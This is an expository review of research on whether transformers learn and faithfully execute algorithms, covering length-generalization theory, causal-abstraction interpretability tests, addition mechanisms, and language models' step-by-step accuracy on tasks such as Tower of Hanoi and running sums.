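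A chain of thought does less to help transformers generalize to longer inputs than it does to expand what they can represent. Kraus and colleagues prove that a C-RASP program that generates its trace from a fixed set of symbols can solve only problems in TC0, the class that already limits a single pass. If the standard conjecture about TC0 is right, this rules out a guarantee for the five-cups problem. Signposts remove the limit by letting the set of symbols grow with the input. An extended version of C-RASP can then produce a trace for any Turing machine, with a length proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of its input.

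### How long the training inputs must be

Suppose a learner knows only that some C-RASP program of at most a certain size solves the task. The training strings must then be long enough to distinguish any two such programs that behave differently. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size, even for programs with only two layers, so the length needed grows faster than any computable function of the size.

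Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, as Yuri Matiyasevich proved. Yang and colleagues turn any equation into a C-RASP program as follows:

1. Split the equation into simple ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z.
2. Represent the value of each variable by how often a letter occurs. For addition, the program only has to check that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's.
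3. For multiplication, use repeated blocks. The string for 3 · 2 = 6 is xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y, which has three x's, two y's and six z's (capitals are separate letters). At every y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y, the z's and Z's must be equal in number. This forces each block to be as long as the block of x's.
4. Join the strings for all the simple equations, and require each variable to have the same count in each of them.

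For any Diophantine equation, a mathematician can write a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If a sufficient training length were computable, the mathematician could run the program on every string up to that length. If the program rejected them all, it would have to be equivalent to a program that always rejects, and the equation would have no solution. This procedure would determine whether each Diophantine equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

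The shortest string that distinguishes two programs can be extremely long. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive integers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that accepts only strings encoding such a solution, with x² represented as a count of letters, rejects every string of 3 × 10¹⁸ letters or fewer, so no feasible training set could distinguish it from a program that always rejects.

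This result applies to transformers that don't round numbers inside attention, so they can compare counts at any length. A transformer with fixed precision throughout can count only up to a threshold. Yang and colleagues show that such transformers correspond to a part of C-RASP that cannot subtract one count from another. For these transformers, training strings of length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and no general bound can be much smaller. For example, the condition "exactly 1,000,000 a's" has a short program, because the number takes only 20 binary digits. If a is the only letter in the alphabet, the only string that meets the condition is a million letters long.

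Training on every string of up to exponential length would require a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that it is enough to train on strings with short descriptions, such as "a repeated 1,000,000 times, then b", which reduces the number of examples to an exponential one.

Their bound also helps explain an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. C-RASP cannot express parity in general, but it can if the number of a's is at most 2k, because a program can list the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k. The conjecture therefore predicts generalization, yet transformers fail even with a limit of around 50. The program's size grows in proportion to k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. Checking for more than k a's takes a single comparison, and the bound for that task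 is only polynomial. Transformers generalized almost perfectly on it. As Zetzsche and colleagues point out, these are upper bounds, so they don't prove that bounded parity needs so many examples.

### A few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) showed how the number and length of training strings trade off for fixed-precision transformers without position codes. One task is to detect whether a string contains every letter of the alphabet. With 15 letters, about 3 in a million random strings of length 15 do, compared with about 60% of strings of length 50. A handful of the longer strings will therefore probably include a positive example, while hundreds of thousands of the shorter ones may not.

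In general, their theorem gives no guarantee below a threshold length C, which depends on the transformers involved, however many strings there are. At length C, the number of strings required can be on the order of s^C, where s is the size of the alphabet. Increasing the length to sC cuts this number by a factor of at least s^C/2. Beyond sC, extra length helps less, and the same amount of data is better used for more strings than for longer ones. Experiments with ordinary training showed a similar trade-off on strings five times as long as those in training.

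The guarantee covers random long strings, so a network can still fail on rare ones. Testing on longer random sums wouldn't have revealed the Neural GPU's problem, because the longest run of columns that pass a carry along in a random sum grows only with the logarithm of the number's length. A run of 20 becomes likely only at around 10²⁰ columns.

### What the bounds mean for a particular algorithm

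The uncomputability theorem rules out a method that would calculate a sufficient training input length for every two-layer program from the program's size alone. A sufficient length exists for any given size, because there are only finitely many programs to distinguish. The theorem doesn't show that any particular algorithm needs long training inputs, and the sufficient length for a particular task may be short.

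Researchers can also calculate bounds for narrower classes, as Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) do in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* for one-layer transformers and some two-layer ones. They show that every long input has a shorter counterpart on which the network behaves almost identically, so good behaviour on the short inputs carries over to the long ones. These bounds don't contradict the uncomputability theorem, because the two-layer networks must respond smoothly to small changes, and simulating C-RASP appears to require abrupt responses.

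The bounds also don't determine what ordinary training will produce. The upper bounds assume an idealized learner, so gradient descent may fail even when the training inputs are long enough. The lower bounds apply to learners that must succeed on every task in a class. A network whose design favours the right rule can still learn one task from short inputs, as the 280-parameter transformer did. Yang and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why transformers in experiments generalize from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but deteriorate on longer inputs. That may be partly right, but the sorting experiments show that initial weights can determine whether a network generalizes even when the task and training data are the same.

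If the algorithm is known, its step rule is a more useful guide than these general bounds. In column addition, two-digit sums contain all 200 combinations of digits and carry, so a network that learned the exact rule for a column and applied it everywhere would not need longer examples. The Neural GPU's training data almost certainly included all of these combinations, but the network still failed to propagate long carries, presumably because training never required it to propagate one across more than 20 columns.

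## Whether a trained network runs the algorithm or something else

The Neural GPU got almost every long random sum right without having learned to carry in general, so correct answers aren't enough to show how a network finds them. To find out, researchers change a network's internal state partway through a run and check whether the rest of the run changes as the algorithm's would.

### Swapping the carry

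A simpler method, called probing, trains a small classifier to read a variable such as the carry from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate a stronger test with two sums:

- 27 + 64 = 91, with a carry of 1 from the units
- 18 + 11 = 29, with a carry of 0

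Suppose column addition works on the first sum but receives the carry from the second. The units digit is still 1, and the tens digit becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer is 81. A researcher can run a network on both sums, take the part of its state that may hold the carry in the second run, copy it into the first run, and let that run finish. If the network uses that part as a carry, it also answers 81. Copying the same part from a run on 35 + 48 = 83, which also has a carry of 1, should leave the answer at 91. If the part held the tens digit of the answer, this copy would change the answer to 81.

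The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about how networks work. Researchers look for an invertible map φ that turns the network's hidden vector into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the carry. A swap has three steps:

1. Apply φ to the hidden vectors from both sums.
2. Copy the carry entries from the second list into the first.
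3. Apply the inverse of φ to the altered list and let the network continue from the result.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every pair of inputs, the network's answer after a swap equals the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. In practice, researchers test many pairs and report the share for which the two answers match.

The map φ is needed because a network may not devote a separate unit to each variable. For example, it could store the carry in the sum of two units' activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, restricts φ to rotations and trains it to make as many swaps as possible succeed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects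 within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to any groups of individual units, but they could after rotating a hidden layer.

Carries in language models have been harder to find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Probes could read the carries, but swapping them rarely produced the predicted answer. On 64 test pairs, swaps using distributed alignment search produced it in 1.6% of cases for an early checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Replacing whole activations just before the relevant calculation never produced it. The model may not use a carry of this kind, or the swaps may have targeted the wrong place.

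### The triviality objection

Philosophers have long worried that it is too easy to find a match between a physical system and an algorithm. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, under a simple definition of implementation, almost anything implements any finite automaton. For example, if a rock passes through four physical states in four seconds, and we label the first "carry 0" and the other three "carry 1", then the rock has gone through the incoming carries of 3,586 + 2,417.

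David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementation requires more than a sequence of labels. The system would also have to go through the right states if the input were different, and the rock wouldn't. If the algorithm's state has several components, such as two digits and a carry, the system must have separate parts that affect one another in the corresponding way.

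The swap test includes both of Chalmers's requirements, but a version of the objection still applies. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, that each possible answer has some hidden vector that produces it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can do the algorithm's work itself, by identifying the input from the hidden vector, computing what the algorithm would do, and selecting a new hidden vector that makes the network give that answer.

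Their experiments show that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, swaps succeeded every time in untrained language models with random weights, and they also succeeded in small trained models that couldn't do the task.

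### Restrictions on the map

The most common reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Such a map can't do much computation, and later layers can easily read information stored linearly. But networks don't always store information that way. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's position in the size of its contribution. A linear map would miss such a mechanism.

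Another option is to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. In the sentence task, simpler maps began to work as training progressed, and the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for that intuition. There is also no agreed standard for how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map.

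Some philosophers would instead require the map to use natural parts of the system, or parts that there are independent reasons to think represent something. Geiger and colleagues accept a very permissive definition of implementation, but they argue that a match explains little unless it helps predict what the system will do on new inputs. This requirement is the most relevant here because faithful execution concerns every permitted input. The flexible maps for the sentence task did not meet it, since they failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data.

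Even a linear map that works on new inputs can be misleading. Suppose a hidden vector has two entries, x and y. The first is 1 if the sum has a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. The second is normally 0, and later layers add 10 to the answer if it is above 1 and subtract 10 if it is below −1. The network doesn't use x, so changing x alone has no effect. Now let φ replace (x, y) with (u, v) = (x, y − x), and treat u as the carry:

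| | x | y | u | v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 29 |
| 27 + 64 with the second sum's u | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 81 |

The swap gives the same answer a carry would, because the map has connected an unused signal to an unrelated control. *Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature and proves that suitable linear maps exist under certain conditions, and suitable rotations under stricter ones.

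The paper reports a likely case in Llama 3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. The team found no carry in this model using rotations alone, but using a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, they found one that responded well to swaps, including on new sums. Removing those two dimensions from the model's activations lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The team could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry wouldn't do. Models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores these dimensions, but together these results make a genuine carry there unlikely.

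Researchers can also test whether two networks share an algorithm without first guessing what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, and check whether the two sets of variants have similar hidden vectors. They tried this on transformers built to run six hand-written algorithms for detecting whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The method distinguished all six, and rated the four based on sorting as more similar to one another than to the two based on counting. Researchers could compare a trained network with a known algorithm in this way if someone had compiled the algorithm into weights.

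### What networks do when they add

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned modular addition, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then wrap back to 0. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is 2.

For inputs a and b, the network stores the cosine and sine of θa and θb, where θ = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines them using identities from trigonometry, such as

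cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb).

The network gives each possible answer c the score cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is at its maximum of 1 for the right answer. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart from the right answer reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, and no wrong answer scores close to 1 on all of them. This is an algorithm, though few people would have thought to look for it. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks can also solve the same task with other algorithms.

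Large language models seem to add in a less orderly way. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues looked for an addition algorithm in pretrained models and found a collection of heuristics instead. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), these heuristics respond to ranges of inputs, and the models don't behave as if they were carrying from right to left. For example, one unit might favour answers in the 90s when both inputs are close to 45, while another favours even answers. Many such heuristics together can often find the answer, though none is enough alone.

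Anthropic found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suggest how partial methods can combine. For 36 + 59, if one path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 90 to 99, and the other finds that the last digit is 5, only 95 fits. Neither path needs a carry. If the first path's estimate is too far off, the last digit is still right but the answer is wrong by at least ten. Dalton describes Anthropic's evidence for algorithms as suggestive rather than definitive.

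Haiku nevertheless described carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. A model's account of a calculation it did without writing anything down is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer. Steps it writes before answering are different, because it can read them back. Dalton found that blocking Olmo's access to its written carries changed the final checkpoint's later predictions more than blocking random passages did.

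Networks can learn to carry under the right conditions. Quirke and colleagues had already found that small transformers trained on addition have parts that handle carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication represents carries explicitly when its text is suitably formatted with separators. The paper argues that large models lack such a representation because their training data never required systematic carrying. This is plausible, but comparing a small specialized model with a large general one can't isolate the effect of the data.

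### Trained graph networks against compiled ones

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compiles breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford into attention-based graph networks to provide a known mechanism for comparison. In the Bellman-Ford network, each node stores four numbers: its distance from the source, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its route, and its own label. Attention picks the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance. About 500 parameters are enough, and the result is exact.

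They also trained at least 128 networks of this type on each of three algorithms and tested them on graphs larger than those in training. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and traces | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Answers only | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

(The first row includes some runs with less favourable settings, so it understates the benefit of traces a little.)

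Saldyt and Kambhampati measure how closely a trained network follows the algorithm by checking how well it predicts the algorithm's intermediate states and how often its attention matches the compiled network's. Trained networks partly matched the algorithm in the first steps and then diverged, even on breadth-first search, where their answers were nearly always right. Across networks, accuracy was not strongly related to either measure.

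This is good evidence that accurate networks often don't follow the textbook steps, but it doesn't show that their methods are unsound. A network could attend to different nodes and still compute the same distances. It could also track which nodes it has reached without being able to output this in the trace's format, as Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge. The design also favors a different method, because it uses road lengths to direct attention and produce the final answer but doesn't include them in the nodes' states. When the researchers added a way to include them, average accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose to 90.7%.

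They suspect that ordinary training favours algorithms with few sequential steps. Breadth-first search can explore many nodes at once, whereas depth-first search seems to require one step after another. Longer traces don't explain the lower accuracy on depth-first search, because accuracy on breadth-first search was still 92.9% when its traces added one neighbour at a time. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks did learn depth-first search perfectly, but with rounded states and supervision at every step.

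A trained network can also contain exactly the expected mechanism. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a graph network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, using a few graphs of at most 6 nodes and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. It then looked for the network's circuit, the small set of connections responsible for its behaviour. The method compares a normal input with a corrupted one and estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference in output. It builds the circuit from complete input-to-output paths that contain the highest-scoring connections.

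The circuit needed only 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the same minimal set that theory predicts for Bellman-Ford. On graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the error to about 21,871, so it was both sufficient and necessary. The full network worked well on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but it used a larger circuit at that point, which the penalty reduced to the final one by about pass 3,000.

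He and colleagues then trained a network to find shortest distances and also to say which nodes the source can reach within two steps. It got every reachability question in the test right, but it didn't run a separate breadth-first search. Its output for reachability was

2.6463 − 0.2927d,

where d is the network's internal measure of distance. A positive value means that the node is reachable. Unreachable nodes start with a distance of 1,000, so the shortcut usually works. The output turns negative once d exceeds about 9, however, so a node at the end of two very long roads would count as unreachable. Breadth-first search ignores road lengths and would never make this mistake. The test set was large and included much bigger graphs than the training set, but it didn't expose the shortcut.

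### When a different mechanism matters

If a network's answers are right on every permitted input, a user who needs only the answers has no reason to care how it finds them. Quirke and colleagues' left-to-right method differs from column addition and is provably correct. The mechanism matters to someone who wants to read or alter the intermediate states, and it matters much more when nobody has checked every input. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and often want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after more training. The reachability formula shows how knowing the mechanism helps: it suggests which graphs to try next. (Researchers can also try to turn a circuit into a proof about all inputs.)

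Heuristics tend to fail where a small error in an estimate changes the answer. When adding numbers, this happens in columns whose total is close to 10. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined the mistakes that several leading models of the time made on long sums. In most cases, the model either shifted one number relative to the other or got a borderline carry wrong, carrying from a total of 9 or failing to carry from a total of 10. These two kinds of mistake made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shifted numbers often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, possibly because the models read several digits as one token. Occasional random slips in column addition would not be expected to produce either pattern, since they would affect a total of 4 as often as a total of 9.

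A model's errors don't always show which mechanism produced them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that models otherwise add the digits correctly, so it treats a digit that is one too low as a missed carry and a digit that is one too high as an invented carry. But a model that answers 81 for 27 + 64 could have missed a carry, or it could have used a path like Haiku's and estimated the size of the sum badly. Telling these apart requires intervening inside the model.

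The error pattern still helps predict failures. *AI-rithmetic* found that borderline carries, which occur in columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10, mostly go wrong independently, each with some probability p, so a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 such columns. If p were 1% and the model made no other errors, it would get about 83% of these sums right, compared with 37% if every column were borderline.

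## Language models following a written procedure

When a prompt contains the whole algorithm, the model doesn't have to find a method or learn one from examples, so its errors come mostly from carrying out the steps. Many of the tests use reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

### Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test uses Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 moves for 3 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

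One procedure finds each move from its number. Write the number in binary and find the last 1. Its position, counted from the right, is the disk to move. With three disks, disks 1 and 3 always go round the pegs in the order A, C, B, and disk 2 goes round in the order A, B, C:

| Move | In binary | Disk | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 1 (smallest) | A | C |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | A | B |
| 3 | 011 | 1 | C | B |
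| 4 | 100 | 3 (largest) | A | C |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | B | A |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | B | C |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | A | C |

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Claude solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with 5 disks. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and with a few more they solved nothing.

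The models failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the algorithm. Supplying the algorithm didn't help in Checker Jumping either, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a given method should take much less work than devising one. They concluded that the models are limited in following logical steps.

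The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of room to write more. They failed at inconsistent points. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, it made only about four correct moves of an 11-move solution.

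### Output limits and programs

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, the Apple team's limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, which need about 41,000, but not for 13, which need 82,000. But most models failed before 9 disks, where the list of moves needs only about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that this is well short of the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway, and cites an output that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

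Stopping early explains some of the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but probably not most of them. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded to critics by reporting that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks.

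Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple team had counted these cases as failures. The team later dropped them, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The failures with three pairs remain, since that puzzle has a solution.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that they knew the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether they could execute it, because an ordinary computer would run the program and generate all 32,767 moves.

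Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) found in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that o4-mini, working only in text, sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. With access to Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it detected the mistake by running a simulation and switched to another plan. GPT-4o had the same tool but carried out a faulty plan without detecting the error.

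Other researchers still asked models for moves but changed how they had to produce them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for a few moves at a time, from one model or from two that took turns. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) write in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* that performance in that study varied substantially with the design and complexity of the task. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) had the model make each move by calling a tool.

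### How small error rates limit long runs

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It completes H steps without error with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Horizon at s = 50% | At s = 90% | At s = 99% |
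|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that single-step tests hide this gain, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny. Designers can also raise per-step accuracy by having several models vote on each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The same relationship between accuracy and length would hold for a person who made slips at random.

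Small errors that accumulate over many moves explain much of the apparent collapse on Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. An error rate of 0.67% per move would produce that result. At the same error rate, the success rate on the 9-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, would be about 3%, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden failure when success is plotted against the number of disks.

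Shojaee and colleagues argue against one version of this explanation, in which the errors come from random sampling of tokens. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, and it still failed at 8 disks. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model can still give the highest probability to a wrong token, which greedy decoding doesn't correct.

With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move on average for any number of disks, but Claude went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10. A constant error rate also doesn't explain the result in River Crossing, where failing after four moves suggests that the model had no correct plan to follow.

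### A running sum and the effect of past mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a simpler task to isolate execution by giving the model both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of many common five-letter words a value from −99 to 99. The plan comes from the user, who names one or more words in each turn. The model has to look up their values and add them to a running sum. If "chair" is 42 and "grape" is −17, a sum of 100 becomes 142 after "chair" and then 125 after "grape".

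In the first experiment, the user named one word per turn and the models answered without a chain of thought. The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns.

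The models' step accuracy fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right value to its own previous sum, even if that sum was wrong, so the decline did not come from one wrong sum making every later sum wrong.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. If accuracy at turn 100 was low even after an error-free history, the length of the text was the cause. This was partly true of the smaller models. But accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers put more mistakes into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but also got worse after a faulty one.

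This is probably because language models learn to continue a text's existing patterns, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more. But the correct next sum depends only on the latest sum and the next word, so earlier mistakes should make no difference.

Thinking stopped earlier mistakes from making Qwen3 models less accurate. Models that wrote a chain of thought in each turn were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, since they did not refer back to earlier answers and the software removed their earlier chains of thought. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't think, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the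 problem.

### How many steps fit in one answer

The team then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn. Without written steps, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. The limit on sequential steps per token is not enough to explain this failure. A network can add groups of numbers in parallel, so it could in principle handle a much longer list in one pass, but these models had evidently not learned to do so.

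Writing out the steps made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to think, handled more than 100. The table gives the longest lists that four other models added correctly at least 80% of the time, and the error rate per step that would produce exactly 80%:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
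| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates are only a rough guide, because they assume independent errors and because a model can group the numbers instead of adding them one by one.

### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues tested procedures in which a later step may need a result from several steps before. For example, a prompt might give the inputs x = 6 and y = 3 and these instructions:

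1. Let S₁ = x and S₂ = y.
2. S₃ = S₁ + S₂, which is 9.
3. S₄ = S₃ − S₂, which is 6.
4. S₅ = S₄ / S₂, which is 2.
5. S₆ = S₅ × S₃, which is 18.
6. S₇ = S₆ − S₄, which is 12.
7. Return S₇.

One study generated 55 datasets of 1,000 problems each and tested 15 models with publicly available weights on them, using greedy decoding. Average accuracy fell from 63% for procedures with 5 steps to 20% for those with 95. Letting steps use any of the previous seven results, instead of only the latest, lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points.

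Many failures had causes other than arithmetic mistakes. The share of outputs that contained an answer in the required format fell by almost 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. That is more than half of the total drop in accuracy, although some of these runs would have been wrong anyway. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered near the start of its output without writing the steps. Other models skipped steps. For one with 7 billion parameters, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points. A program counted phrases such as "Step 4", so it could miss steps that a model laid out differently. Models almost never corrected a wrong answer once they had given it.

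These averages don't follow the horizon formula. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps corresponds to about 91% per step, which would give less than 0.02% over 95 steps, not the observed 20%. The most likely reason is that the average combines very different models and tasks. Accuracy was about 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division, so correct answers to the easy problems can keep the average up even when models no longer solve the hard ones.

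The multiplication results are also weaker evidence than the others of how well models follow a procedure. Some products exceeded 10¹⁹⁰, and the scoring program compared answers to three decimal places, so a model could follow every instruction in order and still fail because it could not multiply such long numbers.

### An error formula with two parameters

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that errors grow with the length of the task instead of occurring at a constant rate. In a procedure such as addition, the model should attend to only a few tokens at each step. In practice it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and the resulting errors add up over a long text. A small error does no harm because the nearest token, which the model outputs, is still the correct one. Once the error crosses a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

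They make this precise in three assumptions:

- The error is a vector with q independent directions. Roughly, q is the number of wrong tokens that could compete with the right one.
- In each direction, the largest error during a run of length c follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σc.
- The run succeeds if the length of this vector stays below a threshold τ.

With r = qσ²/τ² as a measure of noise, the probability of a correct run is

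a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity.

For q = 2, the first argument is 1. Then Γ(1) = 1 and γ(1, y) = 1 − e^(−y), so the formula becomes

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The next table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with a constant step accuracy of 99.54%, which gives the same value at 100 steps:

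| Length c | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Constant step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.99% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

The formula gives almost perfect accuracy on short tasks and then a steep drop. For large c, 1/(rc²) is small, and 1 − e^(−y) is close to y when y is small. Accuracy is then about 1/(rc²), so doubling the length divides it by four. For other values of q, it falls in proportion to c^(−q). (The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2q, but the formula itself and the paper's appendix give −q.)

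Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts in total. The eight tasks were list reversal, repeated multiplying and adding, a dynamic programming problem, Tower of Hanoi, decimal addition with and without a prescribed algorithm, binary addition and multiplication. The formula matched the measured accuracies well in nearly every case, with a separate r and q for each model and task.

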